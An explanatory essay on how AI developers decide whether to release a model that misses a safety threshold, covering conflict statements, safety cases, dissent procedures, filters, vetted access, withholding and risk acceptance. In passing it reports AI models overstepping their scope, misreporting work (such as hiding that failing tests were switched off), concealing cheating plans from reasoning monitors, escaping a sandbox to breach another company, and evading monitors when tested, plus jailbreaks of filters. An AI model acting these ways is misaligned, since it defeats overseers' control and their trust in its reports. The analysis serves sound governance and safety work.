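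The reviewers also need a list of options. OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but the company could also have delayed it by a week to test for flattery, or tried a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. The list should give the length and purpose of any delay, because "delay" alone sounds like doing nothing. It should also include older versions and their known faults, since the model OpenAI had to go back to had a milder form of the same fault.

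Finally, the chair should ask each reviewer by name for a written position before the discussion starts. Asking "Any objections?" at the end of a long meeting means counting silence as agreement.

### A conflict statement for the invented release

All of this fits on one page, with the results first. The estimates of victims and losses use the developer's earlier assumptions about scams and account for harmful answers that its tests miss.

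| | Current model | Release candidate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 70% | 76% | none |
| Harmful compliance in tests | 2.0% (20 of 1,000) | 3.4% (340 of 10,000) | 3.0% |
| 95% lower and upper bounds | 1.3% and 2.9% | 3.1% and 3.7% | |
| Estimated scam victims per year | 50 | 85 | 75 |
| Estimated losses per year | $100,000 | $170,000 | $150,000 |

The rest of the page holds what the numbers leave out. The names and findings are as fictional as the release.

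| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to offer the candidate to all subscribers on 12 May. |
| Threshold missed | The candidate complied with 3.4% of harmful test requests, and the ceiling is 3.0%. |
| How sure we are | Chance is an unlikely explanation. An earlier test of 1,000 requests gave 2.6% and was inconclusive. |
| What we gain | The candidate completes six more tasks in every 100. |
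| Not tested | Flattery, and conversations of more than 20 messages. Our written rules cover both. |
| Finding 1, from testers | Two of eight testers got an answer the model had refused by asking again more politely. Examples attached. Tom Brandt (training) to answer by 6 May. |
| Case against release, by Ruth Hallam (billing) | The victims are mostly not our customers. We chose 3.0% in January, when we already expected the next model to be better at its tasks. |
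| Options | Release to everyone; release to vetted business customers only; delay three weeks for more safety training and a new test; keep the current model and drop the candidate. |
| Positions before discussion | Brandt: release to business customers. Hallam: delay. Priya Nair (product): release to everyone. |

The row of estimated losses is there as a reply to anyone who points out that 3.4% is below the tolerable rate of 3.75%. The estimates are guesses, so the page should not present them as more authoritative than the test result. If reviewers disagree about whether there would be 85 victims or 60, the sentence on the missed threshold is still true.

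The page has no recommendation, because everybody would read the launch team's recommendation first and the other entries would start to look like objections to it. The testing team should write the page, and the launch team should be able to correct factual errors but not change the wording of the missed threshold.

Some developers will find a page like this too blunt to keep on file, because a lawyer could read it in court. That worry is reasonable, but leaving the conflict out of the file doesn't remove it. Lawyers suing OpenAI already quote its published apologies.

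### Safety cases

A conflict statement shows that results disagree, but not whether the reasoning from those results to "safe enough" is sound. For that, engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a longer document called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe its usual parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model can't help with that attack". Evidence is a test result or another established fact. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and authors often leave it out because it seems obvious.

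The most useful part is writing down the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For the GPT-4o launch, the claim was roughly that the update was good for users, and the evidence was that users in a short trial liked it. The argument had to be that whatever people like in a short trial is good for them. Few people at OpenAI would have agreed with that, since the company's own rules prohibited the model from flattering users. More evidence of the same kind would not have helped, because the evidence was sound and the flaw was in the argument.

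The same exercise works on the invented release. A product manager who wants to launch could claim that real harm will stay within the limit, citing a test result of 3.4%, which is below the tolerable rate of 3.75%. The missing argument is that the test finds every harmful answer users could get. The developer already believes it finds only four fifths of them, so the claim fails at that step.

Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification and predictable components, and stay valid until somebody changes the design. Developers discover what a language model can do only after training it. A supplier may also change its model without telling the companies that build on it. A safety case for a model therefore has to name the exact version and lapse when that version changes. Lee and colleagues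 also want someone outside the developer to check each case, and a register to keep old versions so that auditors can see what changed.

The main criticism is that safety cases can create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They had treated the work as paperwork and left roughly 40% of the hazards open. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the method itself has this weakness, because people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

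The criticism seems right about safety cases that the launch team writes and nobody challenges. It applies less if the person writing the case against release works from the same document and must find its weakest argument. A short safety case with one step marked "we are guessing here" is more useful to a reviewer than a 200-page one with no guesses marked. For an ordinary update, the conflict statement and a few sentences of argument are probably enough. A full safety case makes more sense for severe harms, where tests alone can't settle the decision and it depends on a chain of reasoning.

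### Formal dissent

Asking reviewers for their positions helps only if those who disagree can do something about it. At NASA, engineers' warnings have sometimes failed to stop a launch, most famously before the loss of the shuttle Challenger. The agency has a written procedure for disagreement in NPR 7120.5, its requirements for managing spaceflight projects. Team members can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Dissenting Opinion.

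A dissent qualifies only if the dissenter believes the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review, and asks for the dissent to go on record. The two sides then write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. Once a representative of each view approves the text, it goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

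The joint document is the part most worth copying. When both sides have to write down together the facts they agree on, the dissenter has to say exactly what is wrong, and the other side can't easily dismiss the objection as a feeling. OpenAI's testers and product managers could have agreed that users liked HH, that the company had no test for flattery, and that its rules forbade it. The people above them could then have seen that they disagreed only about what to do.

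NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety dissented in this way at the review before the space shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006. Both refused to support the launch because foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Falling foam had led to the loss of Columbia three years earlier. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men put their reasons on record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

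The episode shows that two senior people could object by name and that Griffin, the administrator, knew exactly what they objected to when he made his decision. They also distinguished the danger to the vehicle from the danger to the crew, because the space station reduced only the danger to the crew. One safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, let alone that dissent procedures prevent accidents, since nobody can rerun the launch without the procedure.

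A procedure for raising objections won't help much if people expect to suffer for using it. Tech Justice Law cites a 2024 newspaper report that OpenAI employees had complained to the US financial regulator, alleging that the company illegally barred staff from raising safety risks. An anonymous channel protects people who object, but reviewers can't question them and find their objections easier to ignore. Developers probably need to allow both named and anonymous objections, with named ones as the normal practice.

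The person who decides can also hear the dissent and go ahead anyway. The Florida Attorney General alleges that safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o before its first release in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled them. No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, Altman already knew about the conflict, and a clearer written account of it would not have stopped the launch.

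## What to do when a better model misses a safety threshold

The conflict statement for the invented release listed four options: release the candidate to everyone, release it to vetted business customers, delay it for three weeks, or drop it. The developer could also put a filter around the model or take away some of its tools. The right choice depends mostly on why the candidate failed. A filter can stop a scam letter before it reaches the user, but it will have trouble recognising when an agent is about to delete the wrong machine. Vetting customers keeps out criminals, but it doesn't protect honest customers from a model that misreports its own work.

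### Retraining the model

Retraining changes how the model itself behaves. The developer works out what caused the failure, adds examples or reward signals that correct it, trains the model further and tests the result. Sometimes the developer only needs to go back to a version saved earlier in training, before the problem appeared.

This takes staff time and computing power, and leaves users with the older model for weeks. For every million tasks users give the product each week, delaying the hypothetical candidate by three weeks means 180,000 fewer completed tasks.

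Retraining suits failures that occur in many situations, because no single filter or permission will cover them all. But if the team trains on the same requests that the candidate failed, the model may learn to refuse those and few others. Giving safety more weight in training can also undo part of the quality gain. And a penalty can teach a model to hide a behaviour. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

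### Putting a filter around the model

A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller model that checks the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A team can add one without retraining the main model, and can update it when a new attack appears.

Suppose the developer adds a filter that checks the candidate's answers. In a test on 10,000 new requests, 240 harmful answers get through, a rate of 2.4%. The upper bound is about 2.7%, which is within the ceiling, so the candidate now passes. Task success falls from 76% to 74%, because the filter also blocks some legitimate work, such as a bank's letter that quotes a scam message to warn customers about it. The candidate still keeps four points of its six-point gain. On the developer's earlier assumptions, about 60 people a year would lose money to scams, compared with 85 without the filter and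 50 with the current model.

This filter is fairly poor. It catches only about 29% of the harmful answers and blocks about 2.6% of the tasks that the candidate would have completed. Three weeks of retraining might bring the candidate under the ceiling while keeping its six-point gain. But waiting would deprive users of four points of task success for three weeks in exchange for two extra points afterwards, so it would take another six weeks to make up the loss. A company that replaces its models every two months would be replacing this one by then. The better plan is to release the filtered version now, retrain in the meantime, and switch to the retrained version if it passes.

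A filter and a model's own refusals can look stronger together than they are. If the model complies with 3.4% of harmful requests and a good filter misses 10% of the harmful answers, only 0.34% should get through, assuming the two fail independently. But attackers look for wording that gets past both, and they can split a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. A filter also protects only the developer's own service, so anyone who steals or downloads the model gets it without one.

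A developer can apply stricter settings to some users without restricting everyone else. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Ordinary users keep the normal setting, but a security researcher whom OpenAI flags by mistake may lose access to legitimate help. OpenAI also monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

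### Taking away tools and permissions

If the problem is an agent's actions rather than its writing, the developer can restrict those actions by removing a tool, confining the agent to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), or requiring the user's approval before anything irreversible. When GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the wrong virtual machines, a password that worked only on the three machines its user had named would have prevented the damage, however persistent the model was.

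OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to The Next Web (2026), the released version refuses to write working demonstrations of software attacks, safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like offensive hacking, and access for businesses is off by default. These limits hinder people who need those functions, such as a company's own security testers.

Instructions are a weaker way to narrow an agent's behaviour, because the model can misread or ignore them. In OpenAI's simulated office work, a written policy on when to stop and ask cut the rate of bad outcomes by more than half, but the rate was still 8.0%. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes prompts the company later suggested to developers, which tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check with the user before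 doing anything destructive. This preserves most of the benefit of persistence, since most steps in a long task are easy to undo.

Approval requests lose their value when people stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of requests. The company built a classifier to make many of these decisions instead. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

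Sandboxes can also fail against a capable model. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A developer whose safety argument depends on a sandbox has to test it against the candidate model, because a sandbox that contained the previous model may not contain a better one.

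### Releasing to vetted users first

A narrower release lowers expected harm because fewer people can misuse the model. It works best for abilities that are useful to an identifiable group and dangerous if others have them. Finding software flaws is the standard example. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most capable cybersecurity configurations to approved users, through OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Glasswing and a Google programme for vetted defenders.

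Vetting customers costs the developer money and sales. It also excludes legitimate users who lack the right paperwork, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software. Vetting can fail through a stolen account or a dishonest employee at an approved firm. It can also fail gradually, as the developer approves more customers until the vetted group resembles the public.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough to find an obvious fault, but not to learn much about rare ones. OpenAI also kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, which was probably the more important restriction because it was lasting.

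In the invented release, vetted business customers would ask for help with scams much less often than the public does. But the candidate would still score 3.4% on the test, above the 3.0% ceiling. The developer could apply a separate threshold for vetted customers if it had set one in January. Otherwise, the reviewers should treat releasing to them as an exception to the ceiling.

### Delaying or withholding

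A delay helps only if the developer uses the time for something specific. OpenAI, for example, slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it found that the model might reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. A delay fails if it ends with the model unchanged and the reviewers tired of the subject. It should therefore last until the model meets a test condition, such as harmful compliance below 3.0% on new requests, rather than until a set date.

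Withholding a model means never releasing that version. The developer loses the quality gain and some of what it spent on training. This makes sense when the fault affects much of what the model does, when no safeguard can reliably catch it, or when a better successor is nearly ready. It would be excessive for the hypothetical candidate, because a mediocre filter is enough to solve the problem.

A withheld model can still do harm inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 came from internal evaluations rather than from customers. A decision to withhold a model should therefore also cover who inside the company may run it, with which tools, and for how long.

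### Testing again after every change

Each of these remedies except withholding, such as adding a filter or changing the model's permissions, creates a system that nobody has tested. The developer should therefore rerun all the blocking measures, not only the one that failed, because fixing one problem often causes another.

The version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI released for ordinary ChatGPT conversations in November 2026 is a mild example. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its rules) better than before but refused slightly more legitimate requests in tests with difficult prompts. On harmful requests that combined text and images, it did better than GPT-6 Sol overall but slightly worse on extremism. A team that had retested only jailbreaks would have missed both declines.

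A retest must use new requests but the same settings, grader and number of tries as the first test. If the hypothetical developer had planned for up to three retests and divided its 5% error allowance among them, the upper bound for the filtered candidate would be below 2.8%, so the candidate would still pass.

A few skilled testers who know how the filter works should also spend some days attacking it, a test the bare model didn't need. The 10,000 requests came from people who weren't trying to beat the filter, whereas real attackers will learn that it exists and adapt. The developer should repeat the relevant tests when it extends access from vetted customers to everyone or gives a tool back to an agent.

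### What safeguards have cost in practice

The best-measured filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, mostly about chemical and biological weapons, and used a language model to turn it into training examples for an input filter and an output filter. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

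The team tested the improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts and, to measure over-refusal, on a sample of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The filters performed less well in a public challenge in February 2025 with 339 participants. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different questions.

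A successor from January 2026 screens every exchange with a check that takes very little compute, partly by using the main model's internal activity. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The system used one-fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that processed every exchange in full.

Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning, a loss that Huang and colleagues (2025) called a "safety tax". They took an open-weight model built for mathematical and scientific reasoning and trained it further on one of two small sets of safety examples. The examples in one set showed the model refusing almost at once, while those in the other showed it reasoning at length before answering. They then measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how well it did on three reasoning tests. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the loss with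 STAR-1, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples in which a model reasons about written safety rules.

| Safeguard | Effect on safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals; 23.7% more computing |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | Still robust in over 1,700 hours of attacks | 0.05% of real traffic refused |
| Training on immediate refusals | Harmful answers fell from about 60% to under 1% | Reasoning score fell from 63.4% to 32.5% |
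| Training on longer reasoning | Harmful answers fell from about 60% to about 31% | Reasoning score fell from 63.4% to 56.3% |
| STAR-1 | Safety scores rose by 40% on average | Reasoning scores fell by 1.1% on average |

In a service with 10 million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals would mean 38,000 extra refusals daily. A chemistry teacher would get far more of them than a novelist, so a developer should measure over-refusal among the people whose work most resembles the forbidden topic. The hypothetical filter blocks a larger share of legitimate work than Anthropic's did, which is plausible because scam letters look more like ordinary business letters than weapons recipes look like ordinary conversation.

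Huang and colleagues' results look like a real trade-off, because the method that removed nearly all the harm also halved the reasoning score. STAR-1 suggests that much of the loss came from the training examples. But the two teams used different models and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Safe-completion training needs no separate filter when the model is in use. Yuan and colleagues found that it made the model more helpful and the remaining unsafe answers less severe. A test that only counts harmful answers would miss the drop in severity.

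Persistence and restraint have also improved together. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its limits when a task is very hard or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, did so in none.

Before-and-after figures exist for four of these conflicts: filtering against over-refusal, refusal training against helpfulness, safety training against reasoning, and persistence against staying within limits. In all four, a later method or model did much better. A fifth conflict, between safety and helpfulness in small agents, remained when Plaut trained them on both goals together. The chat version of GPT-6.2 resembles the first four cases. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026), the update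 raised the rate at which the model followed complex instructions from 62.5% to 78.1%, and its compliance with safety rules in difficult conversations with minors from 77–80% to 91–94%.

These examples probably make the field look more successful than it is, because people seldom publish methods that failed, and companies did much of the measuring on their own models. Most of the improvements also had drawbacks, such as a few more refusals or, in Astra's case, written reasoning that reveals less about misbehaviour. They also took time to develop. Anthropic needed about a year to get from its first practical classifiers to ones that use much less compute, while a release review usually has weeks. Reviewers therefore often do face a trade-off between safety and quality, even if a better method removes most of it a year later.

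### GPT-6.1 Astra: the model OpenAI withheld

On Monday 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* summarizes the newspaper's account in detail. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks without human help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up or cutting corners when a task gets difficult.

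The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want it to do. It was worse at staying within scope, as it went ahead with work without first asking the user and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. ITPro quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Jain described the difficulty as keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy when it runs into friction.

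That explains the first shortfall better than the second, because an agent can finish more tasks without misleading anyone about what it did. The two faults may still have had a common cause, since training that rewards a model for appearing to have finished can encourage both overreach and false reports. In that case, a better reward signal could reduce the dishonesty without making the model less persistent. Even the conflict over scope may have come from this particular round of training, since GPT-6 Astra had done well on both counts a few weeks earlier.

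Retraining was the remaining option because most of the milder remedies would have suited this model badly. Its main advantage was that it could work unattended for long periods, and having to ask permission at every step would have removed much of that advantage. If the release had been limited to vetted customers, they would still have received the same inaccurate reports. A log of the agent's actions, kept by separate software, would have helped users check what it had done, but only if they read it.

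OpenAI planned to retrain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. A base model comes from the first and usually longest phase of training, so OpenAI lost much less than a whole model. In November, OpenAI described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as something it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

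In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that some users responded to OpenAI's decision to scrap the model by promising to switch to Anthropic's, and that losing a launch just before a developer conference hurts. Jackson thinks the decision was right but objects to a private company making it.

OpenAI withheld only the Astra version of GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is the safety report for another version, GPT-6.1 Terra. A third version, GPT-6.1 Sol, was on sale to developers by the time its successor arrived in November.

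Two other events from the same month are easy to confuse with this one. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this model was not the one whose release OpenAI paused. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks included using fake identities to deceive software developers.

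OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for doing worse than GPT-6 Astra, which had serious faults of its own. Yet it had released GPT-5.6 Sol even though that model went beyond its users' instructions more often than its predecessor. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's standards had risen, since it says it strengthened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face breach in July. Another is that GPT-6 Astra's good results on OpenAI's own tests had made the comparison harder to pass. GPT-6.1 Astra might even have been better than Sol at staying within limits, but readers can't check because Jain's published remarks contain no rates.

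### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it would withhold 6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, each at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's test of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance, it scored 6.2 points higher while writing 22% less text. OpenAI also cut prices for developers by 20%.

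Withholding 6.1 therefore delayed the improvement by a few weeks rather than losing it. This conclusion is rough because, without scores for 6.1, outsiders cannot tell how much of its particular strength in long, unattended tasks remained after retraining.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the launch. According to the main findings, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents. But both were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A programming agent might, for instance, truthfully report that all the tests pass but mislead the user by not mentioning that it had switched off two that failed.

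Resistance to jailbreaks had also fallen during development. OpenAI responded by adjusting the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers a partial remedy. As usual, this gives up some helpfulness for safety, and people with legitimate reasons to ask risky questions are the most likely to notice. OpenAI also planned to limit the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a smaller, separately approved group, and expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The release thus combined retraining, safeguards around the model and vetted access.

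GPT-6.2 Astra probably did meet the bar on scope. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra there, but 6.2 was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on most of the relevant tests. OpenAI also warns in its developer guide that 6.2 may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, which suggests the same conclusion.

It is much less certain that 6.2 met the threshold for honest reporting. It was worse than GPT-6 Astra at disclosing known obstacles, and leaving them out is close to the fault that helped to stop 6.1. The lapses may have been rarer or less serious than in 6.1, so that 6.2 met the threshold. Or OpenAI may have decided that better results elsewhere made up for them, which is a trade-off that a threshold should rule out. The published findings fit either explanation.

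The test results also deserve less trust than before. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores from a model like this mean the developer is falling behind on safety, which seems right, at least for the good scores.

To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how often each model misreported its work on the same test, and the highest rate OpenAI would accept. OpenAI's public explanation of its September decision includes neither the failed model's rate nor the limit. Publishing both would cause the company some embarrassment but reveal little to competitors, since GPT-6.1 Astra is not for sale. OpenAI could also keep the numbers private and let an outside evaluator run the same tests on the withheld model and its successor,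 then publish only whether each passed.

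## Accepting the risk that remains: who decides and what is recorded

With its filter in place, the hypothetical candidate complies with 2.4% of harmful test requests, under the 3.0% ceiling, and completes 74% of its tasks, so it can be released. But suppose the product receives a million harmful requests each month. If the test rates held in ordinary use, the candidate would give 24,000 harmful answers a month, compared with 20,000 from the current model. If the tests detect only four fifths of harmful compliance, as the developer believes, the figures would be 30,000 and 25,000.

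A model can therefore meet every threshold and still do more harm than the one it replaces. The ceiling allows some of this harm, and some comes from situations that nobody tested, such as conversations of more than 20 messages. The total can also grow after release, even if the model doesn't change, if more people use it or attackers find a way past the filter.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Ziosi and colleagues leave acceptance out of their list of ways to mitigate risk because it doesn't reduce harm. But it makes a named person answerable, and it can commit the developer in advance to reversing the decision if things go badly. A developer that launches without recording a decision accepts the same risk, but no particular person is responsible for it.

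### Accepting a risk and granting an exception

In January, the developer set a threshold for how much harm it would tolerate in exchange for a useful product. Accepting the filtered candidate's risk, which is below the threshold, applies that decision, whereas releasing the unfiltered candidate, which is above it at 3.4%, would require an exception.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows why some people would forbid all exceptions. In July 1985, after finding damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for flight after flight, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. A presidential commission found that the senior managers who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. The manager who granted the waivers was also responsible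 for keeping the boosters flying, and each safe flight made the next waiver look more reasonable.

On the other hand, a ban on exceptions encourages people to hide them. A team that can't get an exception at 3.4% may reclassify some harmful answers as harmless, choose an easier test, or persuade the company to raise the ceiling to 3.5% permanently. An open exception that lasts six weeks does less damage than any of these. Keeping to the threshold can also be more dangerous than making an exception, as in the earlier example where attackers had broken the current model's refusals.

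Airlines have a workable compromise in which a regulator approves a list of equipment that may be broken at takeoff, with time limits for repairs. In the American system, the limit is three days for some items and ten for others. Anything essential to safety that isn't on the list has to work. The airline and the regulator therefore agree on the exceptions before a full plane is waiting at the gate.

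An AI developer could similarly rule out exceptions for severe or irreversible harms and allow them for other harms under narrow conditions. The reason for an exception should be a fact about the threshold, the test or the current model, not a quality gain. Someone more senior than the person who accepts ordinary risks should grant the exception and set an end date, and the same threshold should still apply to the next candidate. If the developer needs three exceptions to the same threshold in a year, it should either change the threshold openly or start enforcing it.

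### Authority that rises with severity

A project manager can reasonably accept the risk of crude jokes, but nobody would want the same person to accept a risk of mass poisoning. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, builds this idea into a procedure. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the accident it could cause and by how likely that accident is, and a matrix turns the two ratings into one of four risk levels. A separate Pentagon instruction specifies who may accept each level:

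| Risk level | Example | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fatal accident, expected occasionally | The top acquisition official of the service |
| Serious | Fatal accident, unlikely but possible | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium | Fatal accident, extremely unlikely | The programme manager |
| Low | Minor injury, expected occasionally | The programme manager |

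For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree.

The matrix would suit the invented release badly if copied unchanged, because it rates the severity of a single accident. A fraud that costs one person $2,000 falls into the lowest category, which covers losses under $100,000. Because such frauds would be frequent, the risk would be rated medium, and the manager running the project could accept it whether there were 60 victims a year or 60,000. The developer should therefore also base authority to accept risk on the total expected loss per year. For example, the head of product might accept up to $50,000 a year and the chief operating officer up to the $150,000 limit. Only the chief executive, with the board's agreement, could grant an exception for anything higher.

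A second problem is that a programme manager may accept even a catastrophic risk if it is improbable enough. That is sensible when engineers have decades of data on how often a valve fails. No such data exists for loss of control over an AI system, so a manager with an optimistic estimate could keep the decision from reaching anyone senior. Severity alone should determine who decides on harms of that kind.

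The standard's treatment of software fits AI better. It states that the probability of a software failure is difficult to estimate and can't be based on historical data, so engineers instead grade software by the severity of what could go wrong and by how much control it has without human intervention. The most critical grade requires the most thorough analysis and testing, and a team that leaves part of that work undone must record the software's contribution to risk as high. An AI developer could adopt this rule almost unchanged. For example, if an agent can make payments without approval, the risk would count as high until somebody has tested whether it makes unauthorised ones.

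### Keeping assessment separate from the launch

The testers should state the remaining risk, and a manager with wider responsibilities should decide whether to accept it. If the testers make that decision, the launch team can blame them for any harm and will press them to report a pass. The head of product shouldn't make it either, because that is the person who most wants to launch.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a similar separation. A developer that signs it must make at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring its work on large-scale risks, and that executive may not also run research or product development. Other people, either internal auditors or outsiders, must check that the process works.

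According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give outside organisations more access. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will be able to work with some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI linked the arrangement to a commitment it had made in an accord with the White House. These organisations can publicly contradict the company's assessment, which constrains it, but the announcement gives them no say over releases.

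Future scam victims have no equivalent of the military's user representative. The hypothetical developer could ask a bank's fraud department or a consumer group to comment on its estimates before anyone accepts the risk. This would be slow for a monthly update but feasible for the developer's yearly review of its ceiling.

### A risk acceptance record

The conflict statement described a disagreement and left the decision open. The acceptance record states what somebody decided and what would reverse it. Here is one for the filtered candidate, as fictional as the rest of the release:

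| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the candidate with its output filter to all subscribers on 26 May. |
| Risk accepted | 2.4% harmful compliance in tests (240 of 10,000, upper bound 2.7%), against 2.0% for the current model. About 60 scam victims and $120,000 in losses a year, against 50 and $100,000. |
| Evidence | The filtered version passed every blocking measure on new requests. Three testers attacked the filter for four days and found one way round it, which was to split a scam letter over several messages. |
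| Reasons | It completes four more tasks in every 100 than the current model. The losses are within the limit we set in January. Retraining needs three more weeks. |
| Not known | How it behaves after 20 messages. Whether it flatters users more: six of ten testers thought so, which is inconclusive. |
| Dissent | Ruth Hallam (billing): "Ten more people a year will lose money so that our subscribers can have a better assistant. We could wait three weeks." |
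| Answer to the dissent | Over three weeks, the expected difference is less than one victim. If retraining fails, we will reconsider. |
| Conditions | The filter must read the whole conversation before launch. Conversations end at 20 messages until we have tested longer ones. No new tools. |
| Monitoring | Each week, people label the answers to 2,000 harmful requests from real use. |
| Triggers | More than 60 harmful answers: label a second sample within two days. More than 60 again: return to the current model within 24 hours. |
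| Who can order the return | The safety engineer on duty, without asking anyone. |
| Accepted by | Marta Lindqvist, chief operating officer, 22 May. |
| Expires | 31 July, or when the retrained version replaces this one. Without a new record, the current model comes back. |

Hallam's objection is good, and Lindqvist's answer only partly meets it, because "less than one victim" depends on the developer's guesses about scams. The record includes both, so if the losses turn out to be much larger, nobody can claim the question never came up.

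The trigger of 3.0% is 60 harmful answers in a sample of 2,000. If the true rate stays at 2.4%, a weekly sample will exceed 60 by chance about 4% of the time, or twice a year, which is why the first result leads only to a second sample. If the rate rises to 3.4%, a sample will exceed 60 about 82% of the time, and two in a row will do so about 68% of the time. So the developer would probably notice the increase within days, though it could take longer. This assumes that harmful requests in real use are about as difficult as those in the test. If the real requests turn out to be easier, the developer should lower the trigger after the first few weeks, but it shouldn't be able to raise the trigger without a new record.

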